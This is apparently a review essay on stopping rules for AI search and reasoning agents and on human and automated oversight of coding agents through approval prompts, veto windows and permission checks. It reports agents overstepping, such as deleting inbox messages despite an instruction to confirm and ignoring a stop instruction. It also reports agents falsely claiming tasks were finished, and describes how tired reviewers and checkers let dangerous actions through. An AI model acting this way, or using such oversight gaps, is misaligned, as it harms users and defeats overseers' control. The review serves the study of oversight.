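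Most of the agents kept searching after judging five results in a row useless. Five of the seven each went on to answer at most 7% of the questions where this happened. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered 1 of 292. Claude Haiku 4.5 used up its budget on 282 of 284, although it could often have answered from memory. When the software made it answer after the fifth useless result, it got 114 of the 284 right.

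If every useless result means that the search failed, an agent that knew the design should keep searching after each of the first three useless results and stop after the fourth. Four of the six kinds of tool fail on the first search, and three of those four recover later. Two of the three kinds that fail twice recover, as does one of the two that fail three times. Only the permanently broken tool fails a fourth time. The agents didn't know the design, but a long run of failures was still evidence that the tool was broken, just as a long tie was evidence that the fire alarm's sensor was broken.

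Misplaced optimism about continuing doesn't explain the agents' behaviour either. The team asked three of the smaller agents to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering at 595 decision points, but it answered at 32 of them.

### Separating the evidence from the clock

An agent that answers after five useless results may be responding to the results or to the number of steps it has taken. If the tool fails from the start, both counts rise together. Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that always answers at its sixth action, whatever it has found. A simple measure that compares how often an agent answers after long and short runs of failures gave this agent a score of +0.5, as if it were responding to the evidence.

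They therefore compared decisions at the same step. For example, suppose two agents have each seen five results. The first called all five useless, while the second found something useful in the second result and called the last three useless. The contrast is the first agent's probability of answering minus the second's, averaged over decisions made after three to six results. It is zero for an agent that follows a clock or waits for a deadline, because both histories are equally long. It is positive for an agent that stops when useless results pile up.

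The contrast can also be negative, if an agent answers more often when it has found something useful earlier. That may be sensible, so a negative contrast alone doesn't prove that an agent ignores failures. A second analysis separated the effect of useful results from that of useless ones. Each additional useless result lowered the three smallest agents' probability of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points, so failures did not make them more likely to stop.

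### What happens when the prompt explains the rules

To test whether the agents lacked some piece of information, the team added candidate pieces to the prompt one at a time. They then had the software apply a stopping rule itself. The table shows the contrast and the share of questions answered correctly for two of the open models, averaged over the six kinds of tool.

| What the team added | Contrast, Llama-3.1-8B | Correct | Contrast, Qwen3-32B | Correct |
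|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.02 | 26.3% | −0.07 | 50.9% |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.19 | 26.9% | +0.01 | 51.7% |
| Permission, the budget and a countdown | −0.10 | 31.2% | 0.00 | 58.1% |
| Permission and a written rule to stop after five useless results | +0.09 | 26.7% | +0.08 | 52.6% |
| Permission, the budget and a price for each search | −0.17 | 31.7% | +0.09 | 57.5% |
| A running count of useless results | −0.14 | 26.6% | – | – |
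| Software that enforces the rule of five | +0.37 | 32.8% | +0.33 | 57.2% |
| The budget and the enforced rule | +0.27 | 33.7% | +0.19 | 57.8% |

Qwen3-8B stopped earlier when it was allowed to answer from memory, but it did so indiscriminately. When the tool was going to recover after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result. The written rule only partly worked, and only for the two models in the table. Even when agents were given a running count and asked to weigh continuing against answering, they didn't use the count to decide when to stop.

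Stating the budget raised success, but it made the agents follow a fixed schedule. The three smaller models mostly answered at the eighth and last action. When the team doubled the budget, they answered at the sixteenth, and on a failing tool they made about twice as many searches without getting more questions right. The larger model, Qwen3-32B, had a contrast of zero, even though it answered at around the sixth action, which looks like a response to the evidence. With the doubled budget, it made 46% more searches for no gain.

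An agent can reasonably wait for a known deadline if searching is free, just as an agent watching the conveyor had no reason to decide early. Waiting is wasteful when searches cost money or the limit is generous. Success rates can't show whether the waiting was wasteful. For Qwen3-32B, for example, the budget prompt scored slightly higher than the enforced rule.

### A rule of five, applied by the software

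Under the enforced rule, the software removes the search tool once the agent has judged five results in a row useless, so the agent can only answer. The rule itself guarantees the positive contrasts, so the useful findings are its effects on success and on when the agent stopped.

Success rose by 2.6 to 6.4 percentage points for the four open models and from 50.1% to 59.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. When the budget doubled, agents using the rule still answered at the same action. On a second task, checking whether claims are true, the gains were 13 to 20 points, partly because a guess is right half the time.

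Some of the gain comes from making the agent answer at all. The team also ran the rule with "useless" verdicts given at random moments, as often as the agent gave them. For Llama-3.1-8B, these random verdicts produced 3.5 of the 6.4 points. The real verdicts beat the random ones by 1 to 3 points for all three models in this comparison.

The five-failure limit came from 100 practice questions, and it suits tools that recover within three failures. In an extra test, the tool recovered after five failures, so the rule made the agent stop just before a search that would have worked. The rule lowered Qwen3-8B's success in that condition by 21 points and Qwen3-32B's by 14.

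Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that partly stopped on the evidence without any prompting, with a contrast of +0.12. The team measured this contrast from the known times of the tool's failures because it hadn't saved most of Sonnet's verdicts. Sonnet still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the rule would have applied. Enforcing the rule raised its success on a permanently failing tool from 40% to 51%. Over all six kinds of tool, the gain was 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance with only 100 questions.

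Skill at reasoning or searching doesn't seem to give agents this ability. When the tool failed permanently, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with its reasoning mode on, compared with 11% with it off. But with reasoning on, it also answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions where the tool would have recovered after two failures. Search-R1, a model trained by trial and error to use a search engine, was no more likely to answer after a longer failure than after a shorter one at the same step.

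### Long searches that find nothing

Search agents show a similar pattern outside this artificial setting. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a test in which researchers let search agents keep their tools but removed the documents that supported the answers. The agents then did worse than they had with no tools. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% correct to 8.0%, and Kimi-K2.6 from 25.5% to 2.3%. Like Claude Haiku 4.5, these agents could have answered some questions from memory, but didn't after their searches failed to find the evidence.

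A long search can be reasonable when an agent has not found what it needs. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that 77–94% of search episodes added no new evidence, and that searches ending in a wrong answer ran about two to three times as long as successful ones. In 48–64% of the failures, the agent never found a document containing the answer. It kept searching because it still lacked the answer, which the paper calls rational. The better fix for such an agent may be a better query. But by the 25th step, the share of questions for which each agent had found a useful document was within 10 percentage points of its final level. After that point, further searching is unlikely to help an agent that has found nothing.

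### Answering too soon

Other agents have the opposite problem and answer too soon. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SeekBench, which evaluates each step of an agent's search as well as its final answer. The team collected 28,493 searches by agents built on a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B. Another language model rated every set of search results as clear or unclear, and as sufficient or insufficient. An agent answered too soon if it had never received results that were both clear and sufficient.

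The untrained agent did this in 63.1% of its searches. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, did it in 35.3% of theirs. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they answered with poor evidence.

Later work usually quotes a higher figure from the same paper, 76.5%, which comes from a separate analysis of when the trained agents answered relative to when good evidence arrived. The 35.3% figure is more clearly defined, but it may be too low. The rating compares each result with the query that produced it, so a result that answers only the first half of a two-part question can count as sufficient.

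Search-R1, also tested in SeekBench, had the lowest rate of answering too soon (22.6% of searches) but the highest rate of giving no answer despite having good evidence (18.7%). Training had mostly made it reluctant to answer. Setting the threshold too high for every question reduces premature answers but increases missed ones, and the agent still can't tell when its evidence is sufficient.

Agents also often stop too soon in longer office-style work. In *DOGBENCH*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked agents to update the user documentation of real software after a code change. The best of seven agents scored 47.3 out of 100. In an audit of 1,267 submissions, 33.1% missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption, and 30.1% stopped at the first page that seemed worth editing and left other pages out of date. One agent wrote that version 4 of Helm, a tool for installing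 software, uses a new method by default for installs and upgrades. That is wrong for programs installed with version 3, which keep the old method unless the user switches.

The agents' effort was almost unrelated to how hard the task was. An agent could settle on an answer early and then spend a long time polishing it, so requiring a minimum number of steps wouldn't have helped much.

In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents act on behalf of patients and can take up to 150 actions per run. Of the 1,053 incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained, and only 21% reached the action limit. Of the final reports that clearly claimed success, 32% came from runs that had missed a required outcome. A software check that relied on the agent's own statement that it was done would have passed all of those runs.

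### Training an agent to recognise enough evidence

*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) taught stopping with pairs of histories similar to those Zhang and colleagues used to measure it. The histories were simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. After every question and answer, a separate model attempted a diagnosis from the conversation so far, which showed how useful the evidence was at that point.

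The team looked for moments when a single answer from the patient raised the rate of correct diagnoses by at least 50%. They labelled the conversation through that answer "stop". Then they replaced the last question and answer with a less helpful one, so that the success rate fell below 30%, and labelled this version "continue". The two conversations were equally long and almost identical, so the only way to tell them apart was to notice the decisive information. The team then trained a small model on the labels, along with a larger model's explanation for each decision.

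After ordinary training on examples of good stopping points, the same small model became more likely to stop as a conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said. This is close to following a fixed schedule. After training with the paired examples, its probability of stopping jumped at the steps where the diagnosis became clear.

The team compared each model with a rule that always asked that model's average number of questions. The untrained model and the one with ordinary training did about as well as the rule, but worse than it on skin conditions, which weren't in the training data. The model trained on pairs beat the rule in both cases, though by less on skin conditions.

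The written explanations had mixed effects. On 102 test conversations, half of them altered to remove the decisive fact, the model trained on pairs without explanations made the right choice 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the model trained with explanations and 56.7% for the untrained model. But the explanations made stopping smoother over the course of a conversation. A classifier trained on the models' internal states also did better when the models had been trained with explanations, though its test set was very small.

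### Cutting a model's own reasoning short

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and its operator pays for every token (a word or part of a word). Much of that text comes after the model has reached its answer. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) give the example of a question Qwen3-32B reasoned about for 1,060 tokens. Two people's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the model has to work out how old the second will be in ten years. The researchers interrupted copies of its reasoning at several points and asked for an answer.

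| Tokens of reasoning | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The right answer is 109, so the second half of the reasoning only confirmed it. But a rule that stopped as soon as two answers agreed would have stopped at 128 tokens with the answer 99, the person's current age.

Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested 3,520 versions of this kind of rule on two models and three sets of mathematics problems. On the problems used for tuning, 478 versions met at least one of the three standards for accuracy and savings that the team had set in advance. On fresh problems, no version met any of them. Testing only on the tuning problems would have made those 478 versions look successful.

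With one of the models, the first answer to appear three times in a row was right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the answer the model gave after it finished reasoning. Requiring twelve matching answers still saved 32% of the tokens, but about one in nine stops settled on an answer that the model would later have dropped. Of those 216 stops, 155 prevented a correction and only 16 preserved a right answer that the model would have lost.

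The interrupted answers aren't independent, because each one comes from the same line of reasoning with a little more added. Treating them as independent is the same mistake as in the fire alarm example, where the sensor reported everything twice. Early in the reasoning, the answers also depend on how the request is worded. Two wordings gave different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% of the time near the end.

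Other methods use a confidence signal. DEER prompts the model for a trial answer at points where the reasoning changes direction, such as at the word "wait". According to *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), it then averages the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of that answer and compares the average with a threshold. A related method stops when entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers, is low enough. Others train a small classifier, known as a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether its current answer is right.

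*Reasoning Theater* (2026) used such a probe on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and stopped the model when the probe's confidence reached 95%. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) trained probes to find the point where a model has settled on its answer.

| Source | Signal | Tokens saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues | Repeated answers agree, best version | 28% | 6.0 points lower |
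| Mo and colleagues | Probability of a trial answer (DEER) | 28% | 0.5 points lower |
| *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* | Trained probe | 26% | 98% of full accuracy |
| *Reasoning Theater* | Probe on internal activity | 68% | 97% of full accuracy |

Only the first two rows use the same models and problems. The large saving in the last row is probably partly due to the test, since a model can often answer a general-knowledge question correctly before it has written much.

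A confidence signal is useful only to the extent that it is well calibrated. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that the Qwen3 models are too confident in their trial answers. For these models, DEER therefore also requires the model to end its reasoning on its own after giving a trial answer. On one set of problems, this second condition alone gave higher accuracy than the confidence threshold alone. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) takes an approach closer to Wald's. It treats the model's settling on an answer as a change in a stream of data, and sets the stopping rule to keep the false alarm rate below a limit.

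### A fixed budget does nearly as well

Most of these savings are measured against letting the model finish. Dong, Qin and Shah compared early stopping with a simpler method, cutting off every question at the same number of tokens. They allowed each method to lose at most 5% of questions, counting a question as lost if the model would have answered it correctly with full reasoning but did not with shortened reasoning. Their learned stopping rule combined several signals, including confidence and agreement between answers.

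Over 15 combinations of model and task, the learned rule saved 22.7% of the tokens on average and the fixed budget saved 20.5%. The learned rule used only about 3% fewer tokens than the fixed budget, whereas theory predicts that a threshold will save half or more compared with a fixed schedule. One reason is that the fixed budget is a cap. A model that finishes early still stops by itself, so both methods start from a model that already adjusts its effort to the question.

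The savings varied widely around the averages. On simple arithmetic problems with Qwen3-32B, the learned rule saved 50.6% and the budget 33.6%. On a broad multiple-choice test with the same model, the learned rule saved 19.2% and the budget 33.4%. Even with full reasoning, models got 18–41% of those multiple-choice questions wrong, depending on the model. Stopping early on the questions they got wrong can't lose a right answer, and the budget cuts off all the long ones without having to identify them. The budget did badly on very hard science questions because one in ten of the questions the model could solve needed more than 5,800 tokens, and the cap had to be high enough to allow for them.

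Checking whether to stop also uses resources, as the scan did in the server example. Each request for a trial answer may require resending the reasoning so far to the model. If each resent token counts as a quarter of a newly written one, a learned rule that checked at 14 points did no better than the fixed budget in any of the 15 combinations.

Both methods need tuning for each task. When the team tuned them on one set of questions and used them on another, the methods exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 cases. Retuning them on the new questions brought them back within the limit every time. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, fixed stopping points lost more accuracy than the probe on every unfamiliar set of questions, so a good signal may transfer better than a fixed token count.

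### Should the rule be in the model or in the software?

The failing-search experiment is a good case for putting the rule in the software around the model. The agents already recognised bad results but failed to add up their verdicts and act on the total, which a program can do with a counter. The rule also doesn't depend on how a particular model responds to a prompt, and an engineer can inspect it and change its threshold. It needn't add much computation either, because in three of the four open models a keyword search of the agent's own reasoning could replace the separate verdicts, and success stayed within a point.

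The case for an enforced rule is weaker when agents stop too soon, because a rule that counts useless results can only act while the agent is still searching. Qwen2.5-7B, which mainly failed by answering early, went from 19.2% to 23.7% correct with the enforced rule. Adding the budget statement, which discouraged early answers, raised this to 37.5%. To stop an agent from answering too soon, the software needs its own measure of whether the evidence is sufficient. That is much harder to build than a counter, since it may require knowing almost as much about the task as the agent does.

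A fixed number in the software can also go out of date. The rule of five hurt agents whose tool took longer to recover, and the tuned stopping points exceeded their error limit on new tasks. A model that has learned to recognise decisive evidence could adapt, as the one trained on pairs of conversations partly did when it moved to skin conditions. For now the evidence favours having the model judge each piece of evidence while the software keeps the total, applies the threshold and sets a cap. Wald's test divides the work the same way, with a likelihood ratio for each observation and a fixed bound for the sum. Having software check an agent's actions as well as its searches raises further problems.

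This arrangement relies on the model's verdicts, which were less accurate when the failures were harder to spot. When the broken tool returned paragraphs on the right topic that didn't contain the answer, the agents called them useless 76–97% of the time. The enforced rule still raised success in this test, but the plain budget prompt did better on the hardest version.

### Is the evidence ready for a decision?

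All these rules assume that the agent chooses between stopping and continuing as before. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, argue that an agent should first ask whether its evidence is ready for the decision, and if not, what kind of action would make it so. They borrow a distinction that the cognitive scientists Kirsh and Maglio drew in 1994 between actions that change the problem itself, such as turning one face of a Rubik's Cube, and epistemic actions, which improve the basis for a later choice, such as turning the whole cube to see a hidden side.

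They divide such actions into three kinds. An agent can acquire evidence it lacks, for example by searching or asking the user a question. It can transform evidence it already has, by sorting it, drawing a diagram or breaking a total into its parts. It can also probe, which means creating evidence that doesn't exist yet. For instance, an agent can build a circuit to find out whether a material conducts electricity, and see whether the bulb lights up.

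An agent can choose among these actions, or decide to act immediately, by comparing each action's value of information with its cost. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan accept that this rule is old, but argue that it can only rank the actions the software makes available. An agent that can only search will never choose to rearrange what it has found, however well it estimates the value of doing so.

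The documentation audit offers some support for this. In 27.5% of submissions, the agent had found the relevant evidence but started writing without turning it into a complete list of what the reader needed, so another search wouldn't have helped. *EviSeek* (2026) tries to build the judgement of readiness into the software for agents that explore simulated rooms. It organises planning and answering around an explicit list of the evidence a question requires, whereas the system it competes with stops when the agent reports 80% confidence.

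The argument has not yet been tested in an experiment, and it leaves open whether an agent would use the extra options. The proposed test would compare agents that are told which action they need with agents that merely have it available. A side experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes close to the second condition. They gave agents a working backup search tool, and the prompt suggested trying it when the main one wasn't useful. With the main tool broken throughout, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B usually switched at the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by its fourth action, and it answered 5% of all questions correctly, compared with 50% when the main tool worked.

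## How well do people review actions at the pace of software?

An agent that can't tell whether it has enough evidence can ask a person, and most coding agents ask before they run a command or change a file. The person then has to decide how long to review the request. Reading it carefully can take half a minute, and the agent may have the next one ready a few seconds later.

### Before, during or after the action

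People can oversee an agent before, during and after its work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits before the agent started, worked out a plan with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains three common terms for human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets its goals and reviews its overall performance.

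A veto window is a limited time in which a person can stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 ten-level scale of automation includes one at level six, where the computer chooses an action and tells the person in time to stop it. At level five, the computer acts only if the person approves.

| Form of oversight | If the person does nothing | Who sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
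| Approval before each action | The agent waits | The person, though the agent determines how many requests arrive |
| Veto window | The action goes ahead when the time runs out | The machine |
| Watching and interrupting | The action goes ahead | The machine |
| Review afterwards | The action has already happened | The person |

Four of the five agent programs tested for *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) let an approval request wait indefinitely. The reviewer can therefore take as long as they like, as in a free-response task in the laboratory.

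A veto window has to leave time to notice the action, understand it and react. Drivers need 2.5 to 3 seconds on average to take over from an automated car, according to *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), but judging an agent's request takes much longer. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people who could see what the agent had already done took a median of 33 to 39 seconds per request. A ten-second window would probably close before most of them had answered.

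With a veto window, an action also goes ahead if nobody reviews it in time. If a reviewer reads seven in ten requests before the window closes and wrongly accepts a quarter of the unsafe ones they read, 47.5% of unsafe actions go ahead. If the agent had to wait for approval, the same reviewer would let through 17.5%, because unread requests would stay on hold. Safe requests would be held up too, which is why companies find veto windows attractive.

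Someone who oversees software by watching and interrupting it has to keep up with its pace. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to.

People who review actions afterwards can choose when to do it, but they can only repair what is reversible. Even when everything is reversible, a late check can waste a lot of work, because an early mistake may spoil every step that follows. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treated the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. In their study, 48 participants supervising agents on multi-step tasks finished 13.5% faster with scheduled checks along the way than with a single check at the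 end.

A simple calculation shows why the best schedule lies between checking after every step and checking only at the end. If a check takes 30 seconds, each step has a 2% chance of going wrong, and redoing a step takes 20 seconds, then checking after every step of a 30-step task adds about 30 seconds per step. Checking only at the end adds about 6 seconds per step, mostly from redoing work, and checking about every 13 steps adds about 5. The calculation counts only time, so it doesn't apply to steps such as deleting a database.

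### What testers did with a dangerous command

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of permission prompts for individual actions, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe, so a 97% approval rate isn't alarming in itself. Users may also turn down a safe plan because they want a better one. Testing whether reviewers catch dangerous actions requires planting some among the requests they review.

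Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). A separate model that automatically reviews each action before it runs blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

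The check alone stopped 800 commands, the testers alone stopped 6, both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. Adding the testers' answers to the check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the drop comes from comparing different people and doesn't show that any one person got worse. It still fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

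Anthropic tested its own product and published the results as it made the automated check the default for most subscribers. The testers weren't working on their own code, so an error wouldn't have harmed them. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more closely. The reviewers were also hurried and in the middle of other work, so the results don't show how a careful reviewer would handle a few important requests. The announcement also doesn't give the share of safe commands that the check blocked, which matters because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones.

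In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it, and he wants more independent confirmation.

Automated checks have done much worse in other tests. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that the checkers in three widely used coding agents wrongly approved 54% to 93% of actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. In one case, a checker approved an agent's proposal to delete another user's files. These actions were harder to recognise than Anthropic's planted commands. For 132 of the 143, nothing in the user's request or the tools' output explicitly prohibited the action.

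Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and people who prefer manual approval may do different work.

### Too little time, or too little to read?

The testers' results look like a tradeoff between speed and accuracy. A working session can involve dozens or hundreds of small decisions, and the agent waits during each one. Ten extra seconds on each of 100 prompts add up to about 17 minutes. Like the students judging asterisks, someone with many more decisions waiting should answer each one quickly. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being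 faster.

The agent usually waits for an answer, though, so the pressure comes from the number of requests and the person's wish to finish, not from a deadline. The person could take longer, but whether that would help depends on what they can see.

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Some unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. In one scenario, the user has allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but several steps earlier the agent copied the raw invoices into that file.

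| What the reviewer saw | Median time | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 85.8% |

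From the first row to the third, people took longer and made fewer dangerous errors, as the tradeoff predicts. They also had more evidence in each successive row, and more time with a short description would not have revealed the invoices. People in the last two rows saw the same facts, but those with the better arrangement answered about five seconds faster and approved fewer unsafe requests. The difference in unsafe approvals could be due to chance, since each group had only 20 people, but nothing suggests that the faster answers were worse. In the drift-diffusion model, the better arrangement raised the quality of the evidence.

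Real prompts are mostly like the first two rows. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products people use show a raw command on a single line. A request to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed reports of 290 incidents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. Approving such prompts without checking them is close to the policy that maximises reward rate when the evidence is nearly worthless.

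Careful reading is even less rewarding when unsafe requests are rare. In the experiment, reviews in the last row of the table took 17 seconds longer per request than those in the first row and caught 31 more of every hundred unsafe requests. Since half of the requests were unsafe, each extra catch took less than two minutes of added review time. If only one request in a thousand were unsafe and people behaved the same way, each extra catch would take about 15 hours, and reviewers would refuse nearly 200 more safe requests. The extra review would be well worth it to stop a command that would wipe out a company's records, but not nearly worth it to stop one that would overwrite a scratch file.

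### Habit, boredom and trust

Testers did worse later in a session even though the planted commands were clearly dangerous whenever they appeared, so time pressure alone doesn't explain the decline. Either the testers sped up or they read less of each prompt. Response times might show which, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't include them.

Part of the decline could be reasonable learning. Suppose a tester starts out thinking that one request in ten is dangerous, and is as sure of this as if they had seen ten requests. After 50 safe ones, they should think that about one in sixty is dangerous, so reading the next one is worth about a sixth as much as before. But it is a mistake to apply the same reasoning to actions that could do great harm. A tester who had read the planted command would have had strong evidence that it was dangerous, even after 50 safe requests.

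People also report approving out of habit. In a survey of 107 practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Almost half, 47.7%, believed they read requests carefully, though evidence from Anthropic's testers suggests that some of them are wrong.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. General carelessness is therefore a poor explanation for these approvals. Developers will have to maintain the code and can read it when they like, whereas a permission prompt interrupts them and holds up the work.

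Boredom probably contributes to poor review, but the evidence is thin. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts reviewed an AI system's grading of student tests. Many checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases. But they had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each, so haste may have frustrated them as much as monotony did.

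As users come to trust an agent, they seem to change how they oversee it more than they stop overseeing it. The Decoder reports that, in Anthropic's usage data, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They had moved from approving each action to watching for trouble. That makes sense if they have learned what trouble looks like, although they then have to keep up with the agent.

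### Decisions under a time limit

Experiments that limit people's time mostly find that they rely more on machines. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies, published between 1993 and 2025, in which time pressure made people rely more on outside tools. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 people made pathology assessments with AI advice. Their average score on a scale of how far they moved toward the advice rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. This increase is modest, and relying on advice isn't an error if the advice is right.

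Evidence is mixed on whether more time makes people more critical of AI advice. Studies summarised in *From 911 to Hospital* (2026) found that people who had enough time after seeing an AI system's advice were less likely to follow it blindly. A study described in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) found that people given more time were more likely to drop their first decision and accept the advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer when the stakes were higher but also deferred more to the system when it was wrong, though the second result was only a trend.

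These results are easier to reconcile if extra time helps only people who can check the advice against something else, such as an X-ray or a log. They can use the time to find a mistake, while people who have only the advice can use it to talk themselves into agreeing. No experiment here tests this directly, but it fits Hossain and colleagues' finding that people did much better when they could see the earlier steps.

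Fewer options don't necessarily help people decide quickly either. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. The drone got into trouble ten times, and each time the person had seven seconds to choose one of six actions. For some participants, an AI system ruled out two, four or five of the actions as unsafe, and it never ruled out the right one. People with two options were no more accurate than people with six. Accuracy rose only when one option was left, and those participants also felt less responsible for a crash than the others.

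At that point the person adds nothing to the decision except someone to blame. The experiment had no group without a time limit, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from having only seven seconds. Its participants were also new to drones. But people in all groups used their right to reject every option in fewer than 2% of decisions, and a veto used that rarely offers little protection, however long people have to decide.

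### Does overseeing make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight wears down the skills it requires. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less its operators practise, and the less prepared they are for the rare cases when they must step in. Someone who approves an agent's work all day gets little practice at doing that work, and may no longer know enough to spot a bad request.

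They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat user approval as a sign of success when training a system, tired reviewers will reward requests that are easy to approve. The system may then learn to write confident summaries and plans that people can skim, which makes the next reviewer less careful.

They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often faster than the user can follow. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Experienced users' more frequent interruptions may be an early form of adaptation.

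Much of their evidence is about the general effects of using AI, such as weaker critical thinking and loss of skill, or comes from developers' own accounts of tedium. The decline among Anthropic's testers fits the argument, but it happened within single sessions, and no study here follows reviewers for months. Fatigue within a session is therefore better supported than lasting harm, and it has simpler remedies.

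Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to improve human review. Organisations can enforce breaks, move people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They can also make sure the person who approves an action isn't the one who benefits from it. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

Organisations can also plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them, as Anthropic once did with its testers. Doing this regularly might improve attention as well as measure it. If one request in a thousand is dangerous and planted ones raise the share to one in fifty, a reviewer finds something 20 times as often, so reading no longer seems pointless. Mitchell and colleagues warn that tracking reviewers this way is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results for other purposes.

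### The case for keeping approvals

People can do much better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who approved or refused each action individually blocked these seven 59.6% of the time, and spent only about eight seconds on each request. Most of what they let through may not have worried them. The rate rises to 68% without a phone call to the airport, which 30 of 34 people approved.

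There were only 18 requests, they were in plain language, and more than a third were out of bounds. Each of these conditions makes reading the requests more worthwhile than it was for Anthropic's testers. But cutting the number of prompts didn't help by itself. In a second group, an automated check handled eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. That group blocked 53.9%.

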